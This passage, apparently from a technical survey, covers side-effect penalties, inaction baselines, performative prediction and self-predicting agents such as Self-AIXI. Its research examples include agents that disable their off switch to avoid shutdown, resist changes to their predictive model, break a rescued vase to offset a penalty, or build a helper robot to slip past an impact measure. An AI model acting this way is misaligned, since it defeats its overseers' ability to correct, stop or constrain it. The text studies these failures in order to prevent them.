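The same choice arises when an agent's beliefs change. Some designs calculate reward from the agent's internal description of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by fooling its sensors. Suppose its predictive model represents "90% sure that the box is full" as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers its time-inconsistency may therefore resist improvements to its predictive model. An agent that ignores it will not resist, provided its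 reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. However, people must then ensure that the reward function still works with the new descriptions.

Everitt and colleagues also propose a design that makes the false prediction only where it is needed. The agent learns its goal from people through a process it cannot influence, such as the counterfactual methods of Armstrong and colleagues. It plans for the different goals it might turn out to have, which makes it less likely to do work it will soon have to undo. But it ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning process, so it has no reason to stop them from doing so if the process goes wrong. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn such designs into practical algorithms and test them where agents can tamper with their rewards.

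## From 2018: doing nothing as the assumed policy in penalties for side effects

Designers can also use an assumed policy to control how an agent affects things its goal doesn't mention. A robot told to carry a box across a room quickly has no reason to go around a vase in its way, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. From 2018, researchers developed penalties for the difference between the world an agent produces and the world that a default policy, usually doing nothing, would have produced.

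### Penalties for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *s* is the actual state, and *s′* is the baseline state against which the agent's effects are measured. *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent making an omelette still breaks eggs because it gets a large reward for the omelette, but it walks around the vase because breaking it would save only a few steps.

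Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state *x*:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big)$$

$R(s;x)$ is $\gamma^N$ if the quickest route from *s* to *x* takes *N* steps, and 0 if there is no route. With γ = 1, only permanent losses count. A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other.

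Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general method, attainable utility preservation. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, $R_1$ to $R_N$, which can be random, and penalises the agent for changing its ability to achieve them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

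The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, $Q_i$ is value according to goal *i*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Spilling paint or breaking machinery makes many goals harder to achieve. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

### Three baselines for a vase on a conveyor belt

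In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a vase will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50. The agent should then leave the vase alone. Whether it does depends on the baseline:

- the starting state, in which the vase is intact
- inaction since the start, under which the vase soon breaks
- inaction from the previous step, which Turner and colleagues introduced and called stepwise inaction

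To simplify, suppose the agent receives a penalty of 5 whenever the vase is broken in only one of the two compared worlds. It receives this penalty at each of ten later steps under the first two baselines, and at most once per action under the third.

| Baseline | Rescue the vase and leave it | Rescue it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Inaction since the start | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 |
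| Inaction from the previous step | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with inaction simulated forward | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 5 − 5 = 40 |

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

The starting state works well as a baseline here only because the designers want the vase to stay as it was. In another test world, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi and is penalized. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt before that happens, preventing a change it would not have caused. Under either inaction baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the state used for comparison, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

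Stepwise inaction avoids both problems but misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Simulating inaction forward from two states, the one after the agent's latest action and the one that would have followed from doing nothing, and comparing the results fixes this. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

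### Two continuations in one penalty

Attainable utility preservation makes two assumptions about the agent's future policy. The term $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing nothing now and then pursuing goal *i* as well as possible, though the agent may not intend to do either.

Turner and colleagues give an example of how this can hide a large effect. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it disables the switch at once, it can stay on forever, which is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. If it does nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, and the penalty is calculated as if it would. The penalty is therefore only 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Simulating inaction for several steps fixes this, because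 the agent then never disables the switch and is shut down.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding shutdown leaves it *more* able to pursue its auxiliary goals than doing nothing would. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder changes people want.

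### Tests from 2019 and 2020

Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five small grids. Each agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, breaking a vase it had rescued, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction simulated forward | None |
| The same, without simulation | Off switch |
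| The same, penalising only losses | Off switch |
| Attainable utility, inaction since the start | Vase |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability, inaction since the start | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. The comparison overstates the advantage of attainable utility as a measure, because relative reachability had a worse baseline. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with stepwise inaction, and both did well in the sushi, vase and crate worlds. The off-switch results are less consistent. In their version of that test, agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone.

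*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. It cautioned that both methods needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. They measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with those that would have formed without the agent, so their measure of success also used an inaction baseline.

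Across four tasks, the penalised agent caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In the only task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 11% more reward. An agent with a simple penalty for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in two of the static tasks, but usually earned no reward in the random one. This fits the argument that the starting state is a poor baseline in a world that changes by itself.

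These results are promising, but the agents faced the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. The penalty's weight also needed careful tuning, because the agent stopped moving when Turner and colleagues raised it far enough.

### Acting through a second agent

Armstrong objected that an agent can keep such a penalty low while its effects on the world grow. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized if its ability to reach a red button changes. Suppose it starts eight steps from the red button, and the short route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one. With a discount factor of 0.9, its ability to reach the red button rises from 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 along the way. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot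 done nothing since the start, it is penalized for this difference at the closest point and may prefer a long detour.

But the robot can build a second robot and send that one along the short route. The first robot stays where it is, so its own ability remains 0.43 and it incurs no penalty. It does have to give up control of the second robot, because being able to order it to the red button would count as one of the first robot's own abilities.

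Under stepwise inaction, the second robot can be even freer. Its builder programs it to keep the builder's ability constant if the builder ever heads for the red button, and otherwise to do whatever serves the builder's goal. The penalty is calculated as if the builder would head for the red button, so it registers no change in that ability. In reality the builder does nothing from then on, which never incurs a penalty under this baseline, and the second robot can pursue the builder's goal without restriction. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* extends the objection to every measure that uses this baseline.

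Simulating inaction forward helps somewhat, because the second robot then sees an idle builder both in the simulation and in reality, so it cannot behave well only in the simulation. Armstrong concluded that a second agent would still mostly defeat limits on *gaining* abilities, which are the main appeal of attainable utility preservation. Requirements to *keep* abilities, as in relative reachability, would still work.

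The trick doesn't require a second agent. A robot that makes itself unable to turn towards the red button can take the short route without a penalty, because even its best attempt to reach the red button would then be slow. The robot gains by restricting its later choices, as Strotz's planner does, but unlike the planner it gives up only options it would never have used.

One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that the penalty cannot distinguish a helper robot from a human, so a robust measure would need specific knowledge about the environment. Another disagreed, citing evidence that simple measures already work in complex worlds. That evidence does not answer the objection, since the agents in those tests could not build helpers. Another proposal was to penalise gains in the agent's ability to achieve its *own* goal, because a helper that kept this ability low would seem useless to the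 agent. But once the helper exists, the agent can again avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Critics added that such a penalty would no longer protect vases.

### When doing nothing is a bad default

If the driver of a car moving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. They suggest following the road as a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

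Simulating inaction doesn't solve this problem and can create another. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once it is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so it has no incentive to stop.

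In a similar example, an agent opens a door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a broken vase and 1 for closing the door. Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives the penalty of 10 when it opens the door, so closing it only raises the total to 11. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the penalty is 10 for leaving the door open and 1 for closing it, so the agent closes it.

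Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore returned to inaction since the start. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later, such as putting flowers in the vase. By itself, this would make the agent take the customer's sushi, because some future tasks need it. They added an imaginary reference agent that follows the default policy from the start and then attempts the same future task. If the real agent would need *n* steps to complete the task and the reference agent *n′*, the real agent's reward for that task is

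$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

If the customer eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. More generally, the reward can never exceed $\gamma^{n'}$, which the agent gets by following the default policy. An agent with no current task therefore has no reason to do anything else. In a world without chance, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

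In tests, an agent using the exact method did not interfere with the sushi. It also caused no side effects in a puzzle with two boxes, where an agent without the method caused two per episode. A larger puzzle with three boxes required an approximate version, which reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04.

The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should neither prevent the accident nor break the vase in the other 90% of cases. The reference agent must therefore face the same chance events as the real one, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual keeps the true starting state fixed. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this in the real world.

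If the baseline is again inaction since the start, the agent again breaks the vase it rescued. One solution is to reward the result instead of the act. If the agent in the earlier table earned 6 at every step with an intact vase, it would net 6 − 5 = 1 per step after the penalty by leaving the vase alone, and nothing by breaking it. Another solution is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

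These fixes don't settle which default to use. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Turner suggested replacing inaction with a simple policy trained to do what would normally happen. Krakovna replied to another commenter that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what *should* happen, because it is meant to avoid penalizing the agent for changes it did not cause. A policy trained to drive normally could serve that purpose on a motorway, but its driving habits, good or bad, would then become the standard.

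### Defaults for language-model agents

Recent work still compares actions with a default but defines the default in different ways. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction and penalises only harmful changes. Penalising only harmful changes led agents to disable their off switch in the 2019 tests. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of attainable utility preservation among several safety objectives. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers software agents that can make payments or send emails, and compares each action with doing nothing or with an inactive alternative fixed by contract. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an agent's performance with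 that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a descendant of attainable utility preservation on language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be weaker models or simple checks, each score the proposed action and a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring. The penalty is the difference between each overseer's two scores, summed across overseers. The scores can be of any kind, so the method doesn't require calculating how best to pursue an auxiliary goal.

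The method also adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works. After each step, the weight changes by

$$\eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operators will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05, a full violation raises the weight by 0.95η and a harmless step lowers it by 0.05η, so one violation cancels 19 harmless steps. The weight therefore settles only if about one step in 20 is a violation.

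Weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with ethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both tests.

The mathematical guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires that a sufficiently cautious agent eventually stops causing harm. If the penalty's weight is high enough, this agent always takes the baseline action. When that action is letting go of the steering wheel on a motorway, each crash makes the agent more likely to let go again.

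## From 2020: predictions that must agree with the policy they produce

A default policy stays the same whatever anyone predicts. Under the equilibrium assumption, a forecast must match what happens after people or the agent itself act on it, as the editor's forecast of 0.5 did for the reviewer. Since 2020, researchers have studied when such forecasts exist, when learning leads to them, and why an agent might prefer a different one.

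### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of such cases. Write θ for a predictive model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its forecasts, and ℓ for the loss, which measures the error. A stable model and an optimal model then satisfy

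$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that model would produce.

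Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. Suppose that if someone forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, the true probability becomes 0.5 + μ + εθ. The stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the one with the lowest expected squared error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25, the results are:

| Forecast | Announced chance of heads | True chance | Expected squared error |
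|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| Stable | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by 7.5 percentage points. It still has the lowest expected error because announcing 80% makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Someone who starts at 65% and keeps retraining moves to 68.75%, then 69.7%, and approaches the stable 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

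$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ, and its slope must change no faster than β as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that factor is below 1. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The editor's reminders had an ε of 0.8, so each revision left 80% of the remaining gap.

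Without these conditions, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose all drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and otherwise they all take the road and cause a jam. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% forever. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 50%, even though no jam occurs when that forecast is issued.

Where stable models exist, many methods find them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm converges to stability if its average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes variants of retraining that converge faster by using several earlier rounds, or that protect underrepresented groups.

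But a stable forecast can also be the worst one by the forecaster's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest expected loss. The same is true of the editor. If he announces *p*, his expected squared error is

$$0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2$$

This is 0.25 at the stable forecast of 0.5 and lower everywhere else, falling to 0.1 if he announces 0 or 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small, but for the editor their bound on the distance is 1.6, and two forecasts can differ by at most 1.

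### What a forecaster gains by steering events

An editor paid for accuracy would therefore announce 0 or 1. Each forecast is off by 10 percentage points, so his pay gives him no reason to prefer the one that gets the review written.

Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided that the report does not affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when reports do affect events, these rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Chan then adds audits to the model, such as a subpoena that reveals whether a financial institution misreported a figure, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive.

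Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked how far a better scoring rule can help by itself. For events with two outcomes, they prove that some rules bring the best report as close as one likes to a fixed point, provided that the forecaster's influence is bounded. The rule has to make errors expensive compared with what the forecaster gains by steering. For example, suppose a forecast *p* earns

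$$e^{Kp}\,[1 + K(1-p)] \ \text{ if the event happens, and } \ e^{Kp}\,[1 - Kp] \ \text{ if it does not}$$

This rule is proper. If *K* is above 8, the editor's best report is 0.5 + 4/*K*. With *K* = 100, he announces 0.54 and the reviewer writes with probability 0.532, so the forecast is off by less than one percentage point. But each extra percentage point multiplies the scale of the payments by about 2.7, which would make the rule hard to use in practice.

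Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can achieve this for events with more than two outcomes. In their simulations of a toy problem, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. They also show that a forecaster who aims for stability instead of the highest score has an incentive to report a fixed point. A designer may therefore do better to change what the forecaster optimises than to keep adjusting the scoring rule.

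### Environments that respond to a policy

People can also respond to an agent's policy when nobody publishes a forecast. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it chose, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But if the car is careful every day, drivers learn this and cut in front of it. Testing single actions therefore gives the wrong answer about the policy.

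Bell and colleagues study environments in which rewards depend on both the action and the policy. They name these environments after Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one. In their version, if the agent's policy takes only the closed box with probability *p*, the average reward is 10*p* for taking only that box and 10*p* + 5 for taking both.

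A policy π is ratifiable if every action it might take is a best action, given how the environment responds to π:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a \mid s) = \max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s)$$

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more whatever *p* is, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both. That policy earns 5, while always taking only the closed box earns 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, can converge only to ratifiable policies. The proof assumes that a learner's value estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that it eventually chooses only the actions with the highest estimates. With enough exploration and suitable step sizes, the first assumption holds in any environment that responds continuously to the policy. These learners therefore can't converge to taking only the closed box, which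 is the best policy in Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring could still settle on that policy, because it would never find out what taking both boxes pays.

Every environment that responds continuously has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may not reach it. In one of the paper's examples where learning does settle, a person must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the person's policy but not the final choice, will be waiting in one of them. Avoiding Death is worth 10. Meeting Death is worth 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. If the person goes to Aleppo with probability *a*, and Death does the same, the two choices are worth

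- Damascus: 10*a*
- Aleppo: 10(1 − *a*) + 5*a* = 10 − 5*a*

These are equal at *a* = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and the best one. If *a* is 0.5, Aleppo is worth 7.5 and Damascus 5, so the learner goes to Aleppo more often. If *a* is 0.8, Damascus is worth 8 and Aleppo 6, so the learner goes to Aleppo less often. In simulations, learners that gave similar probabilities to actions with similar values reliably settled at 2/3, as long as they became more decisive slowly enough. A learner that almost always takes the action that looks best can't settle, because it never mixes the two actions in this proportion.

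In the "Repellor Problem", even the more gradual learner fails. Three actions form a cycle, and each gives a higher reward when the agent often chooses the next one. When all three probabilities are near 1/3, each action also gives a bonus that grows with its own probability. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. But if the probabilities drift to 34%, 33% and 33%, the first action gives a reward of about 2.05 and the others about 2.00 and 2.01, so the agent chooses the first even more often. The bonus disappears further from equal probabilities. If the agent chooses the first action 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the third gives the highest reward, so the agent shifts towards it and then continues round the cycle. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges.

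### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

Value-based learners hold their policy fixed and compare actions. An agent can also treat its choice as evidence about what the environment has predicted, an approach known as evidential decision theory. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, considered agents that make several choices in a row. Such an agent can condition on its next action, or on its whole policy:

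$$E[\text{reward} \mid h, a] \qquad \text{or} \qquad E[\text{reward} \mid h, \pi]$$

For example, suppose an agent finds a coin worth 1 on a table on Monday and another on Tuesday. A reliable predictor has put 10 in a sealed box if it expected the agent to leave both coins, and the agent gets the box on Wednesday. The agent believes that if it leaves Monday's coin, it has a 5% chance of leaving Tuesday's too. If it takes Monday's coin, it will certainly take Tuesday's.

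If the agent conditions on Monday's action, leaving the coin is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 and taking it is worth 2, so it takes the coin. If it conditions on its policy, leaving both coins is worth 10 and taking both is worth 2, so it leaves Monday's coin. An agent that holds its policy fixed takes both coins, because taking them doesn't change what is already in the box.

The first two calculations differ because one treats the agent's later actions as forecasts and the other treats them as choices. Actualists and possibilists differ in much the same way. An agent that conditions on the policy gets 10 only if it can carry the policy out. If the 5% figure is right and the agent can't change it, leaving Monday's coin brings only 1.45 on average.

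### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that conditions its predictions on its next action also needs a forecast of its later actions. It can learn this forecast by observing its own behaviour. The best-known theoretical agent of this type is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches exhaustively for the best plan.

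Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced, doesn't search for a plan. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, and another of policies it might be following, ζ. After each step it updates ξ with what it observed and ζ with what it did. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

This action is the best next one if the agent's later actions follow the self-model ζ. Self-AIXI therefore improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. The self-model then learns from the improved action, so the next improvement starts from a better forecast. This resembles Howard's policy iteration, except that the agent never stops to evaluate a fixed policy. In small-scale tests, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

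Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, but only if its policy is "sensible off-policy". To state the condition, let Δ be the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's own. The expected Δ after the *worst* action for this purpose can be at most 1 + α times the expected Δ after the action the agent really takes, where

$$1 + \alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

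and γ is now the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the difference can be at most about 11% larger.

A condition like this is needed because the self-model becomes accurate only for situations the agent reaches. In the earlier example, a quiet move is worth 5 and a bold move is worth 10 with the right follow-up. If the self-model gives that follow-up a probability of only 0.3, the agent never makes the bold move, so it never discovers that it would have found the follow-up.

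Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the condition holds for any combination of environments and policies.

Occasional random actions solve the problem, because a random bold move lets the agent see how it follows up. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that with such exploration Self-AIXI gets close to optimal performance without the disputed condition, and that how close depends on how often it explores. They prove a similar result for AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, their proof that AIQI comes within 0.1 of optimal allows at most one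 random action in a thousand steps.

AIQI learns the value of its actions under the policy that produced its history. If another agent produced that history, AIQI chooses the action that would be best if the other agent acted afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then remain far from optimal.

### A grain of truth

These proofs also require a "grain of truth". From the start, the agent's beliefs must give positive probability to the true environment and to its own policy, or, for AIQI, to the true distribution of its rewards. This probability can be tiny, because evidence will raise it, but no amount of evidence can raise it from zero.

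This requirement is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its beliefs, and those beliefs must include the policy. If ζ mixes all computable policies, Self-AIXI has to evaluate the whole mixture, which no program can do, so its own policy is not in the mixture. The same difficulty arises when several agents predict one another. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this version in 1993, and for a long time the only known solutions covered small sets of strategies.

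Wyeth and colleagues' solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that call the oracle. Given a program and a number *p*, the oracle reports whether the probability that the program outputs A is above *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

This exception prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output A with probability above 1/2, then output A only if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output A, and always answering no would be wrong because the program would always output A. The oracle instead answers yes half the time, so the program outputs A with probability exactly 1/2, where a random answer is allowed.

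Given such an oracle, a single class of policies contains every computable policy, a mixture of the whole class, and the best responses to that mixture. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this class also contains a version of Self-AIXI, which can therefore hold consistent beliefs about itself. If several agents use the same oracle and explore suitably, they eventually play approximately best responses to one another, even if at first they don't know the game or that other players exist.

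No program can reproduce a reflective oracle exactly, so these agents are not computable. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they have come. The theorems show that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, but they don't provide a method an agent could use to make such predictions by a deadline.

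### Twins who predict each other

Self-AIXI has separate models of itself and its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes "embedded" agents, which use one model to predict both their observations and their actions. An embedded agent can therefore learn about others from its own behaviour. For example, if two AI systems are copies of the same model, what one decides is evidence of what the other will decide.

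This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its twin's choice as independent defects, because defecting pays more whatever the twin does. But suppose it believes that its twin will make the same choice with probability *m*:

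- cooperating is worth 3*m*
- defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*

Cooperating is better if *m* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For a perfect copy, it is worth 3, compared with 1 for defecting.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, so both twins defect. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. Each agent's policy is best given the *true* similarities between the agents in an embedded equilibrium, and best given what that agent *believes* about those similarities in a subjective embedded equilibrium. They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium.

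The subjective kind is a weaker guarantee. An agent that always defects against its copy never sees what the copy would have done if the agent had cooperated, so the agent may keep a mistaken belief about this. However, Meulemans and colleagues give a reason to expect agents to look for similarities with other agents. Their idealised agents give more probability to simpler worlds, and a world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

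### Predicting what trained agents will do

Experiments with ordinary learning agents test a simpler problem, in which an outside observer makes the forecast and the agent never sees it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It then trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five actions and one event, whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen square within five steps.

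Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the puzzle. The predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time when given only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when also given MuZero's plan. The plan isn't a perfect forecast, partly because MuZero searches again at every step and may choose a different action.

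The other two agents, DRC and IMPALA, have no explicit plan. Using their internal activations moderately improved predictions of their actions but did not help predict the event. This may be because the chosen square had no effect on reward, so representing it would not have helped them earn more.

For these two agents, simulation worked much better than explicit plans. The researchers ran each agent's policy in a learned model of the puzzle and gave the result to the predictor. But this depended on an accurate model. When the researchers made the model smaller, replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displayed the agent in slightly the wrong place, action forecasts based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. The results for event forecasts were mixed.

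These results support the on-policy approach of finding out what the agent will really do, though only for one puzzle and over five steps. They don't test the equilibrium assumption, because the agents' policies were fixed and nobody acted on the forecasts. If an operator used such forecasts to decide when to interrupt an agent that was still learning, the agent could change its behaviour in response, and the forecasts would have to account for that.

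### When several forecasts are consistent

More than one forecast may be consistent, even when each takes its own effects into account. Suppose the editor sends reminders only if he forecasts at least 0.5, and the reminders raise the reviewer's chance of writing the review from 0.1 to 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both correct if he announces them, and they have the same expected squared error, so neither consistency nor accuracy gives him a reason to choose the one that gets the review written.

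A learning agent does not reliably reach the best ratifiable policy either. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent plays a game against an opponent that follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. The game has three ratifiable policies: always A, always B, and A with probability 1/3. If the agent chooses A less than a third of the time, B has the higher expected reward, so a learner that starts there moves towards always choosing B, which gets it 1 instead of the 2 it would get by always choosing A.

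Rewarding accuracy favors some consistent forecasts over others, regardless of which outcome people want. At a fixed point *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), so a forecaster who can choose between fixed points of 0.5 and 0.95 does better with 0.95, even if the event is a disaster. The exponential rule that brought the editor close to 0.5 also gives the largest reward at the highest fixed point.

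The objection has little force when forecasts have only a weak influence, because under Perdomo and colleagues' condition there is exactly one stable forecast and so nothing to choose. The objection is much more serious for an agent that predicts its own deliberate choices. For example, a program might ask a reflective oracle whether it will output A with probability above 1/2, and output A only if the oracle says yes. The oracle can then consistently assign A a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1. Choosing between these forecasts amounts to choosing what the program will do, which requires a goal as well as a forecast.

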